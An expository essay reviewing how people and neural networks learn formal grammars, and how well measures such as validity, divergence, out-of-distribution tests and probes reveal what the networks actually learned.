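These rows contain the same fragments of two and three symbols, and each string has one bracket of every kind. To sort them, a learner must track which bracket opened last or use longer fragments. The tester can match those longer fragments too by adding more brackets in the middle.

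The test strings should not appear in the training examples, because the learner could reproduce those from memory. Changing the symbols then tests whether the learner's knowledge is tied to particular symbols, provided it can still tell which ones form pairs. Ferrigno and colleagues used shape and colour to indicate the pairs.

Control groups show how well people can score on the test without learning the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau mention an earlier experiment in which people who had studied no grammatical strings still scored significantly above 50%, perhaps because some strings look more regular. Comparing their scores with 50% would have wrongly suggested that they had learned from studying. Perruchet and Pacteau's own pairs-only group is a stricter control, because it shows how well people can score from knowledge of fragments alone.

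## The strings produced by networks trained on a known grammar

People come to an experiment already able to count and notice repetition, so it is hard to know how much they learned from the strings. Neural networks, however, can start from random weights. Researchers write a probabilistic grammar, sample strings from it, train a network to predict each next symbol, and then have the network generate strings. The training data contains only the sampled strings, not the rules, whereas training data from web pages may include programming manuals.

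Because the researchers wrote the grammar, they can check exactly whether any string is grammatical and calculate the correct probability of every next symbol. They also know the lowest loss a model could reach. For the fair-coin source this is 2 bits per string, so a model with a loss of 2.1 bits is 0.1 bits from perfect. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for English, so in *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) derived a very large probabilistic grammar from English text and trained models on artificial sentences from it. Architectures differed considerably in how close they came to that grammar's lowest possible loss.

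### What each measure misses

The simplest measure is the share of a network's output strings that are valid. A tester can also cut a valid string after a few symbols and check whether the network's continuation makes the whole string valid. Entropy measures variety, so that 10 bits of entropy correspond to the variety of 1,024 equally likely strings. Finally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the network's probabilities with the source's. Here is how two bad models of the fair-coin source would score, namely the table that stores ten strings and the model that looks only at the previous symbol:

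| Measure | Source | Ten-string table | One-symbol window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Valid completions after a cut at five symbols | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 1.99 bits | 4 bits |
| Divergence from source to model | 0 | Infinite | 2 bits |
| Divergence from model to source | 0 | 0.0014 bits | Infinite |

The table writes only valid strings. It also passes the completion test, because the first five symbols of any string are aaabb, aaaab or aaaaa, and it has a continuation for each. The missing strings barely affect its entropy. High entropy can also be misleading, since the window model has twice the source's entropy only because it generates so many invalid strings.

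Training minimises the divergence from source to model. Only this divergence can show that strings are missing, and only if the tester's sample includes some of them. The reverse divergence penalises invalid strings instead.

A similar dispute arose over *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022), which describes a different kind of learner, which searches for short programs that could have generated the strings it has seen. Yang and Piantadosi scored it on only the 25 most likely strings, and Kodner and colleagues objected that a wrong grammar could pass this test. With the fair-coin source, the 25 most likely strings are those up to n = 25. A grammar that gets these right but writes five b's for every larger n would score perfectly, and only about one in 34 million of its strings would be invalid.

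The objection is right about the score. But this learner's answer is a program, which is easier to read than a network's weights, so a critic can check whether anything changes after 25.

### Grammars that are hard to parse

A reader who sees can pair the two brackets immediately. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wanted grammars in which a short stretch of symbols usually has several possible analyses. Their main strings consist of the digits 1, 2 and 3. These are four of the lowest-level rules from one of the grammars, where 7, 8 and 9 are auxiliary symbols:

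```
7 → 2 2 1      8 → 1 2      8 → 3 3 1      9 → 3 3
```

The sequence 3312 could be a 9 followed by an 8 (33 and 12), or an 8 followed by the beginning of a 7 (331 and 2). To decide, a parser has to record which auxiliary symbols could produce each stretch of the string, then combine short stretches into longer ones until an analysis covers the whole string. Computer scientists call this dynamic programming.

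The five harder grammars have seven levels, with three symbols at every level below the starting symbol. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. In the hardest grammar each symbol has three or four rules, and the median string has 247 digits. The grammar's entropy is about 268 bits, which corresponds to more than 10^80 strings. Two other grammars were easier for the networks because they have far more symbols at most levels, which leaves less ambiguity.

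No symbol in these grammars can contain another copy of itself, although Allen-Zhu and Li describe such languages as recursive. Nesting therefore stops at the seventh level, and no string has more than 729 digits. A finite language is always regular, so a finite automaton with enough states could recognise it. Success on these grammars shows that a network can handle long and ambiguous strings, but not that it has a recursive rule like S → aSb.

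They trained networks the size of GPT-2 small, with about 86 million parameters, on 4.9 billion symbols, or roughly 20 million freshly sampled strings. The networks differed mainly in their attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier symbols. The original GPT-2 gives each position in the text its own vector, while the "relative" and "rotary" versions encode the distance between two symbols. In two cruder versions, the weight given to each earlier symbol did not depend on what the symbols were. One of these set the weights by distance alone, and the other averaged over the last 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 symbols.

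The results for the hardest grammar were as follows. The last column is a rough calculation from the earlier bound, that the share of valid strings is at least e^-KL. It assumes that strings average 250 symbols and that errors are spread evenly over short and long strings.

| Attention | Entropy (source: 268 bits) | Divergence per symbol | Valid strings, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 275 | 0.00455 | 32% |
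| Relative | 270 | 0.00043 | 90% |
| Rotary | 272 | 0.00060 | 86% |
| Distances only | 269 | 0.00093 | 79% |
| Uniform averages | 269 | 0.00112 | 76% |

Even a divergence of 0.00455 per symbol adds up to more than 1 over 250 symbols, which lowers the guarantee to about a third. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the original GPT-2 design did not learn the two hardest grammars well, while the better designs mostly produced strings that obeyed every rule. They trained each network only once, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary between runs.

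The sampling method affects such results. Allen-Zhu and Li sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the network's probabilities unaltered. Lower temperatures favour the likelier symbols, and at temperature 0 the network always picks the likeliest one. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025), points out that a network at temperature 0 writes the same string every time, so its accuracy is either 0 or 100%. For example, a network trained on the fair-coin source might give b a probability of 0.501 after the first a. At temperature 0 it would write ab every time, without error.

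Some grammars are much easier to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li also extracted a grammar of English from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-drawn parse trees. Its strings are sequences of word classes such as "plural noun", with an average length of 28. Unlike the digit grammars, it has a rule that puts a sentence inside a sentence. A network with only 135,000 parameters generated valid strings about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million reached 99%. Networks that small couldn't learn the hardest digit grammar. So 99% validity is more impressive for some grammars than for others, and it would help to know how well a model based only on short fragments of strings does on each. Perruchet and Pacteau included a control of that kind in their experiment, but Allen-Zhu and Li don't report one.

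Another variation replaced each digit with a random word from that digit's set. The sets overlapped, so a word could stand for more than one digit. With a 90-word vocabulary and equally likely words, the network with relative attention still produced valid strings about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original design.

### Whether the networks memorised strings

There are more than 10^80 possible strings, so a test string almost certainly wasn't in the training data. The completion test gave a network the first 50 digits of a fresh string, and even those were very unlikely to have appeared in training. The network then had to generate about 200 more digits without breaking a rule, and recalling a whole training string would not help it do that.

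A network might still generate only a small set of strings. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li used the reasoning behind the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. A sample of 20,000 strings contains about 200 million pairs. If a network chose evenly from 10 million strings, we would expect about twenty of those pairs to match. No matches would suggest that the network can generate hundreds of millions of strings.

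The researchers applied the test at several levels of the parse trees, because a network could reuse one outline and vary only the digits at the bottom. They concluded that the networks could generate at least about 400 million different sequences even at the fifth of the seven levels.

This rules out a short list of memorised strings, but the network could still have memorised parts of strings and combined them. A network that stored 20,000 first halves and 20,000 second halves could produce 400 million strings if any first half could go with any second half, and that is still a negligible fraction of 10^80. The divergence figures are better evidence on this point, because a network with a limited stock of parts would give very low probabilities to strings that needed other parts.

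Rare rules are harder to check. Allen-Zhu and Li left them out of their digit grammars, and removed from the Treebank grammar every rule that appeared fewer than 50 times. They explain that such rules require larger networks and longer training, and make it slower to check whether a string is valid. But a network's failure to match the set of strings would be easiest to miss if it involved rare rules. Suppose the source uses a rule 0.2% of the time and a network uses it a thousand times less often. All the network's strings can still be valid, and the divergence rises by only about 0.012 for each choice that involves the rule. Python has many rarely used constructions, so results from grammars without rare rules may be too optimistic.

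### Valid strings with the wrong probabilities

In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) used a language consisting of the numbers from zero to two million in English words. The probabilities of its strings are easy to vary without changing the strings themselves. "Three hundred and one thousand and forty" is valid, for example, but "three hundred one thousand and forty" is not. They trained networks with 6.3 million parameters on a sample of a tenth of the language.

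The networks soon learned the syntax, and only about 0.5% of their output was malformed. More training did not entirely remove the errors. How well the networks learned the probabilities depended on the pattern. In the table, "wave" means that the probability rises and falls regularly as the numbers increase:

| Probabilities in the source | Divergence early in training | Divergence at the end |
|---|---|---|
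| All numbers equally likely | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Rising steadily with the number | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |

(These are estimates by a method that is accurate only when the two distributions are close, so the larger figures are rough.)

The last word of a number is a good guide to its place in a cycle of ten, but not in a cycle of three. In the three-number wave, numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 were about 14 times as likely as those that leave a remainder of 2, but the network gave them all about the same probability. Its strings were still almost all valid, so checking only validity would not have revealed the error.

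This pattern is quite simple, although Ranga and colleagues call it a deep semantic property of numbers. Because 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a reader can ignore the words "hundred", "thousand" and "million", add up the values of the other words, and keep only the remainder at each step. A finite automaton with three states can do this. The network's failure is therefore better evidence of what is easy to learn through training than of the pattern's place in the Chomsky hierarchy, and a larger network, or one trained for longer, might succeed.

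They also found that the networks they had trained on equally likely numbers gave too much probability to short numbers such as "one", apparently because these occur inside longer numbers such as "one hundred and five". Again, all the strings affected were valid.

Writing only valid strings can conflict with matching the probabilities in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some networks on data in which some strings contained deliberate errors. Without a prompt, at temperature 1, these networks wrote faulty strings about as often as the training data contained them. If a tenth of the training strings are faulty, a network that writes only valid strings matches the data less well than one that is wrong a tenth of the time. Code on the web also contains mistakes, so some of a language model's syntax errors may come from imitating its training data accurately.

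### How networks learn the parts of a grammar

A network's final output gives little evidence of how the network learned to produce it. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) tracked small networks' progress on separate parts of a grammar during training. They call these parts subgrammars. For example, the rules for building an expression would form a subgrammar of a Python grammar.

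A network's total divergence is provably the sum of its divergences on the subgrammars. If every string consists of an A-part followed by a B-part, its probability is the probability of the A-part times the probability of the B-part given the A-part. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each part adds its own term to the total divergence.

When a symbol can contain itself, the same error can count several times in one string. If the two rules for S are equally likely, S appears twice on average in deriving a^n b^n, so a slight error in the network's probabilities for those rules counts twice per string on average. If the probability of continuing is 0.8, S appears five times on average, and the error counts five times. This assumes that the network treats S the same way wherever it occurs.

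In the experiments, the networks improved on all the subgrammars at the same time. Schulz and colleagues contrast this with children, who master simpler structures first. Their theorem doesn't require the networks to learn in parallel, since a sum can also fall one term at a time. To prove that they do, Schulz and colleagues had to assume that a training step that improves performance on one subgrammar never worsens it on another.

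Other experiments have found learning in stages. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, used grammars with a fixed number of levels and no recursion, and trained networks to predict only the last symbol of each string. As Schulz and colleagues describe the results, the networks improved in distinct steps, as more data allowed them to use structure further and further from the end. The two studies differ in both the grammars and the task, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks fell somewhere in between. Their internal states suggest that they learned the lower levels of the grammar first and kept improving on those while they learned the higher ones.

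Schulz and colleagues also found errors that a low average loss had hidden. They tested a network that had learned nested brackets very well on two kinds of longer prompt. Its predictions remained accurate when they added complete pairs of brackets, which kept the depth the same, but its errors grew when they added more open brackets, even though the correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every case. Deeply nested strings were rare in training, so these errors barely affected the loss.

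### Similar strings from different networks

The networks with uniform attention help us judge what output can reveal about mechanism. In the journal version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) call uniform attention surprisingly effective. On the easiest of the five harder grammars, it had a divergence of 0.00004 per symbol, the lowest of the five designs. Relative attention, which was best on the hardest grammar, had a divergence of 0.00011. Both figures are so low that the strings would be almost impossible to tell apart.

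Yet the two networks can't work in exactly the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li studied the internals of their standard networks and argue that these networks attend to earlier positions where phrases end. A network with uniform attention can't do this, because it attends to the same positions whatever the symbols are. The two might still share a more abstract algorithm, but their output strings can't establish that.

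Training history can make a similar difference. When Schulz and colleagues trained networks on one subgrammar before the whole grammar, two-layer networks ended with a lower loss than networks trained on the whole grammar throughout. The early training didn't lower the loss of four-layer networks, but their internal representations still differed from those of networks trained without it.

The best of these results are therefore good evidence of a close distribution match on the strings that a source commonly produces. They are weaker evidence of a set match, because a network can omit or mishandle rare strings with almost no effect on the distribution match. They make it very unlikely that the networks rely on a short list of memorised strings, but they don't show which of the remaining mechanisms a network uses. None of the networks had to apply a stated rule, so the results are not evidence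 about rule use.

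## Tests on strings unlike the training data

Networks with different mechanisms can generate almost identical strings when those strings resemble the training data, so researchers look for strings on which the mechanisms would give different results. An out-of-distribution test uses strings that are longer, more deeply nested or otherwise different from those in training. For example, a network that applies S → aSb treats the fortieth level of nesting like the fourth, while one that relies on surface statistics may make errors at the fortieth.

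A model that fails on strings unlike its training data may still have learned the grammar, because it can have a rule but lack the memory to apply it. People who can add any two numbers on paper make mistakes when they add long numbers in their heads. The most informative tests therefore use strings that are unlike the training data but take no more memory to process.

### A shortcut for odd and even

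The parity task can be used to test a learner on strings unlike its training data. After each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, the learner must report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A finite automaton needs only two states for this, and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. Knowing which short fragments are common doesn't help, since changing one symbol anywhere in the string reverses the final answer.

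Recurrent networks, of which the LSTM is a common type, work much like the automaton. They read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. Transformers, the type behind GPT models, process all the symbols at once through a fixed number of layers. There are usually far fewer layers than symbols, so a transformer can't spend one layer on each step of the automaton. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, describe another way to get the same answers:

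```
Symbol                  1     0     1     1     0     1
Automaton's state       odd   odd   even  odd   odd   even

Number of 1s so far     1     1     2     3     3     4
Converted to parity     odd   odd   even  odd   odd   even
```

A single transformer layer can do this. Its attention counts the 1s before every position in parallel, and the rest of the layer converts each total to "odd" or "even". If the layer converts every total correctly, its answers match the automaton's. But a standard layer has no general procedure for finding remainders, so it has to learn which totals are odd from the totals that occur in its training data.

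Liu and colleagues trained small networks similar to GPT-2 on random strings of 100 symbols, for parity and 18 other automata. The networks saw at most a million strings, and parity has 2^100 possible strings of that length, so memorising them couldn't have worked. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind.

Each symbol in the training strings was equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first hundred symbols, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 in all but about one string in 500, and a million strings will almost certainly include none with ninety 1s. The transformers' accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test strings moved further from one half, while the LSTMs' accuracy remained perfect.

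Lack of memory is a poor explanation for this failure. A string with ninety 1s needn't be any longer than one with fifty, and the automaton uses the same two states for both. The network resembles someone who computes quus, since it is right about the totals it was trained on and unreliable about the rest. Liu and colleagues didn't trace the whole computation inside the networks, so it is only a hypothesis that they count the 1s, but accuracy did depend on the number of 1s, as the hypothesis predicts. If it is right, the network has an algorithm that is correct in outline, with one part that covers only the totals common in training, and calling it a mere imitator would be misleading.

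The transformers also did much worse on strings longer than those in training, partly because they hadn't been trained on the later position numbers. Shifting the numbers at random during training helped but didn't remove the problem. Transformers trained to write down the state after each symbol and to attend mainly to recent symbols handled both longer strings and unusual shares of 1s perfectly. But they learned this step-by-step method from different training, so their success doesn't show that the original networks already had it and only lacked room to write out the states.

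### What a network can express and what training finds

A network may fail because its design can't represent a solution, or because training didn't reach a solution that the design allows. Training was at fault for parity, since for any chosen length some one-layer transformer gets every string right, but training produced one that fails on unusual strings.

A proof that a design has limits doesn't always predict how models built on it will perform in practice either. Liu and colleagues also proved that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers can handle certain automata on strings of every length. Their trained networks still exceeded 99% accuracy on automata of this kind at length 100.

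*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) reported results from 20,910 networks trained on 15 tasks from different levels of the hierarchy. On the higher-level tasks, more training data did not help some designs handle longer strings, even though the networks were large enough to learn the training data perfectly. Adding a stack or a tape as memory could help. That fits the theory, since context-free languages need a pushdown automaton, but engineers supplied the stack and the networks only had to learn to use it.

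Other researchers have trained networks to recognise valid strings instead of generating them. The choice of invalid strings matters here as much as in experiments on people, where fragments can reveal the answer. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs often did better than transformers. Adding training objectives that earlier researchers had used as substitutes for recognition didn't reliably improve the results. The paper leaves open why transformers do so much better on natural language than on formal languages.

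Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, worked out what a transformer would need to recognise context-free languages of any length. Their transformers repeat a block of layers more often for longer strings, and they have blank "padding" symbols after the input as working space. The cost depends on the grammar. In this table N is the length of the string, and the third column ignores constant factors:

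| Type of context-free language | Padding grows as | Padding for 100 symbols | Repetitions grow as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | N^6 | A trillion | log N |
| Unambiguous | N^3 | A million | (log N)^2 |
| Unambiguous and linear | N^2 | Ten thousand | log N |

A grammar is unambiguous if no string has two parse trees, and linear if each production rule has at most one auxiliary symbol on its right-hand side. The two rules for a^n b^n meet both conditions. For arbitrary context-free languages, the methods proven to work need an impractical amount of padding, but more efficient methods may exist.

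Jerad and colleagues also trained such networks. The networks often recognised strings better than transformers with a fixed number of layers did. The largest gains were 4 to 8 percentage points, on harder languages such as palindromes and nested brackets of two kinds. Those gains are modest, given the proofs that perfect recognition is possible.

### States that the next symbol doesn't reveal

Strings can also be unusual without being long. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, considered a model that learns from strings that follow a finite automaton. They proved that if the model allows exactly the valid next symbols after every valid beginning, it can produce exactly the valid strings, which is a set match. (Here a model "allows" a symbol if it gives it more than some small probability, such as 1%, because networks never give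 exactly zero.)

A model can be nearly perfect by this measure and still be far from a match. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column can hold 1,000 discs, and a model gives every column a probability of 1/7 regardless of earlier moves. Its moves can be illegal only if some column is full. If every combination of column heights counts equally, no column is full in (1000/1001)^7 of them, or about 99.3%. The model therefore almost always predicts a legal move without keeping track of the board.

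A better test comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two beginnings lead to the same state of a language's smallest automaton exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is valid after only one of them, but the shortest such continuation may be long. The language a^n b^n illustrates the idea, although it has no finite automaton. The next symbol after either aaa or aaaaaaa can be a or b. Both beginnings can also be followed by two or three b's, but only aaaaaaa can be followed by four.

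Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests. The compression test takes two beginnings that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two beginnings that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations allowed after one but not the other. The model that ignores the board treats all positions alike, so it would pass every compression test but fail every distinction test.

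They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training string gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
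|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction: model's separating continuations that are right | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction: true separating continuations that it recognises | 20% | 24% | 100% |

(The 100% figures for the next turn are rounded. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's internal activations.)

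These models are good by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. That model's low distinction scores are partly due to its training data, because a perfect model of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, and this test counts that as an error. The third model is the fairest case because it was trained on random walks, which don't have this bias. It distinguished different states almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently.

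The scoring is strict, however, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of beginnings and counted a single disagreement as a failure. The model would also score about 50% if each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of causing a failure. When the researchers considered only the next turn, the model scored 100%.

Random slips in using a correct map, like those a speaker makes despite knowing the grammar, don't explain the third model's errors. Vafa and colleagues tested this by reconstructing a map from the model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The reconstructed map had many streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They then inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much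 closer to the real one.

They also forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. For the model trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, and to 6% when the chance was 10%. The average training route had nearly 40 turns, so a 1% chance per turn affects about a third of routes, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The model trained on random walks was much more robust, and about half its routes were still valid when the chance was 75%.

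The board game Othello gives the clearest evidence that these results depend on the training data. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial games. The championship model scored 0% on the compression test, and the other scored 98%. When a tenth of the moves were random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the other completed 97%. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence that bad moves are legal.

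General-purpose models from 2024 and earlier showed the same weakness on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it scored only 21% on compression because it often judged a further statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set.

### Prompts that break one condition

A detour leaves the string valid, but a tester can also start with an invalid string. Training on valid strings doesn't determine how to continue an invalid one. A string belongs to a^n b^n exactly when it has equal numbers of a's and b's and every a comes before every b. The prompt bbaab breaks the order condition, and no continuation can fix that, but adding one a would still make the numbers equal.

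Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained several types of network on six languages of this kind. Each prompt broke one condition, and they measured how often the finished string satisfied the other. Mamba is a newer type of network that also carries a state from symbol to symbol, and the xLSTM is an extension of the LSTM. "Chance" is the score for picking every symbol at random:

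| Condition broken by the prompt | Condition tested | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | xLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String starts with b | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 59% | 68% | 45% |
| b's before a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 7% |
| a's before b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 30% | 44% | 66% |
| pair up and nest | [ ] pair up and nest | 13% | 54% | 64% | 69% | 98% |
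| a's, then b's, then c's | Equal numbers of all three | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| pair up | [ ] pair up | 13% | 100% | 68% | 77% | 98% |

These figures average the highest accuracies over five runs, so they are somewhat generous. Accuracy often varied widely between runs. For the transformer on equal numbers of a's and b's, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points.

No type of network is best on every language. The transformer leads on most of the languages above the regular level but does badly on the two languages that require tracking parity, which fits its trouble with parity in the earlier experiments. On those two, it also scored below chance on prompts that broke no condition, even though its average loss was close to the LSTM's. Its low scores there are therefore not specifically a failure to generalize to new prompts.

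The results for a^n b^n are easier to interpret. Every network in the table obeyed both conditions perfectly on ordinary prompts, and their losses were nearly the same, but scores on the broken prompts ranged from 30% to 66%. The networks had therefore learned different things, or at least applied them differently.

It is less clear that a high score means a network has learned the grammar. A network that used only the rule S → aSb could fail the test, because the rule doesn't cover strings such as bbaab, while a network that used one mechanism to count a's and b's and another to check their order would pass. Success is therefore better evidence for two separable mechanisms than for a context-free rule. The order in which the transformer learned also supports this, since it first favoured strings with all the a's before the b's, whatever their numbers, and later narrowed these to strings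 with equal numbers.

People don't always pass these tests either. In a pilot study, volunteers saw three valid strings and then completed five broken prompts for each of two languages. They did better than chance, but worse than the transformer on a^n b^n. The group was too small for firm conclusions, but if people who understand the pattern often don't extend its condition to broken strings, it would be odd to require a network to do so as proof that it has a grammar.

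Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a rational learner should continue a prompt that breaks the grammar's rules according to the simplest explanation of its training data. This standard is reasonable, but training on valid strings can't enforce it.

### Unfamiliar languages in a prompt

Strings unlike the training data of a general-purpose language model are hard to identify, because that data covers so much of the web. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, avoided this problem by generating random languages, each defined by a three-state finite automaton over the alphabet a, b and c. In one task, the model was given 30 valid strings of ten symbols and had to complete a new prefix. In the other, it was given a single string with a label after every symbol but the last, 1 if the string so far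 was valid and 0 if not, and had to predict the final label.

One such automaton treats a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2, and accepts a string if the sum is divisible by three. Each symbol is followed by a label, which is 1 if the sum so far is divisible by three and 0 otherwise. The string bcab has running sums of 1, 3, 3 and 4, so it becomes b0c1a1b0. After a 1, the next label is easy to predict, since a leaves it at 1 and b or c changes it to 0. After a 0 followed by b, the next label depends on whether the remainder was 1 or 2, and both remainders are labeled 0.

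The researchers compared the models with n-gram methods, which look for earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and copy what followed. They also tried every possible three-state automaton that fitted the examples:

| Method | Completing a string | Predicting the last label |
|---|---|---|
| Every three-state automaton | 100% | 96% |
| 6-gram | 92% | 94% |
| 4-gram | 90% | 91% |
| Best language model without a hint | 83% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 89% (Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters) |
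| GPT-5 without a hint | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-5 with a hint, best wording | 88% | 97% |
| Simple guessing | 53% | 69% |

Without a hint, no language model matched a 4-gram model. On string completion, all of them did worse than a method that scored 85% by ignoring the given beginning and looking for an ending common to the examples. Surface statistics work well on these languages because in many of them a short run of symbols leads to the same state wherever it occurs.

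The results with hints weaken Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. When the prompt explained that the labels came from a three-state machine, GPT-5 predicted them as well as the exhaustive search did. It evidently could work out a small automaton from examples, but didn't do so reliably until it was told what to look for. The prompt's wording also affected string completion, where GPT-5 scored 66% when the prompt described an automaton and 88% when it described the same problem as a house whose rooms had doors leading to other rooms.

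The explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the divisible-by-three automaton suggest a fragment-based approach. It had received the description of the house with three rooms. In 60 of these explanations, it often noticed that a left the label unchanged, but never that the labels depended on a sum. It was right 94% of the time when the last label and symbol were enough to settle the answer, and 44% of the time otherwise, which is no better than a coin toss. (A written explanation needn't match the computation behind an answer, but here the pattern of errors agrees with it.)

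GPT-5, the newest model in the experiment, dates from August 2025, and the researchers tested it on only 30 automata, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Even with hints, the experiment did not test whether a model could apply rules separately from whether it could infer them. The hints gave the number of states but not the transitions between them, so the model still had to infer the rules from examples before it could apply them.

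## Looking for the rules inside the network

Researchers can record every number that a network computes while it reads a string. They can also change any of those numbers and see what happens to the output. This lets them test mechanism match much more directly than they could from output strings alone.

### Reading a variable from a network

The usual tool is a probe. To find out whether a network tracks how many brackets are open, we run it on thousands of strings, save its activations (the numbers it computes) after each symbol, and label them with the correct count. Then we train a probe to predict the count from the activations and test it on new strings. The simplest kind, a linear probe, can only use weighted sums of the activations.

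A probe may be accurate because the network computed the depth or because the probe did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels, which it could only do by memorising them. They call this a control task, and the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task its selectivity.

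Their real task was to identify grammatical categories, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Grammatical categories | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe's score is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a model looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

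*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't contain information about random labels. If the activations identify each word clearly, a probe only has to look up the word's label, so a high control score partly reflects the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot gets a worse score on this measure.

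Random labels are also a poor control for variables that a probe could calculate itself. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard dealt with this problem in work from 2023 and 2024. They trained a transformer on programs that move a robot around a grid, each preceded by examples of its starting and finishing grids. The training text never showed the grid partway through a program, but a probe could read these intermediate states from the transformer's activations, and it became more accurate as the transformer trained.

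The probe might have been running the programs itself, using the activations only as a record of the instructions. To check, Jin and Rinard reassigned the instructions' meanings, recalculated the intermediate states, and trained a new probe to read those states from the same activations. If the original probe had been doing all the interpretation, the new probe should have learned the new meanings about as easily. It did worse, so at least part of the interpretation was already in the activations.

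This result concerns meaning rather than grammar, and it is evidence against the view that such models learn nothing about what code does. It doesn't show that the transformer used the intermediate states to choose its next instruction, because Jin and Rinard changed what the probe had to predict but not the activations.

A probe may also detect something simpler than the experimenter intended. Jiang (2026) notes in *Refit the Probe* that depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so it is easy to read from any network that counts symbols. The strings `([` and `[(` have the same depth but need different closing brackets next. A probe for depth therefore can't distinguish a network with a counter from one with a stack. To do that, a probe would have to read which brackets are open and in what order.

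### Removing what a probe finds

A network may compute a variable without using it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers often train a linear probe to predict the variable from a weighted sum of the activations, then delete the direction defined by those weights from the activations while the network runs. They take a large drop in performance as evidence that the network needs the variable, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

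Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a network stores the same fact y in two places, so that its activations are (y, y), and the probe uses the first. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). If the rest of the network relied on the first copy, performance collapses even though y can still be read from the second. If it relied on the second copy, performance doesn't change even though the network needs y.

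Jiang trained a new probe after each deletion, and each was about as accurate as the original. For a network that tracked whether the number of 1s was odd or even, the probe's accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after. For bracket depth, deleting the direction reduced the network's accuracy on the task by close to a third, but a new probe could still read the depth as well as before.

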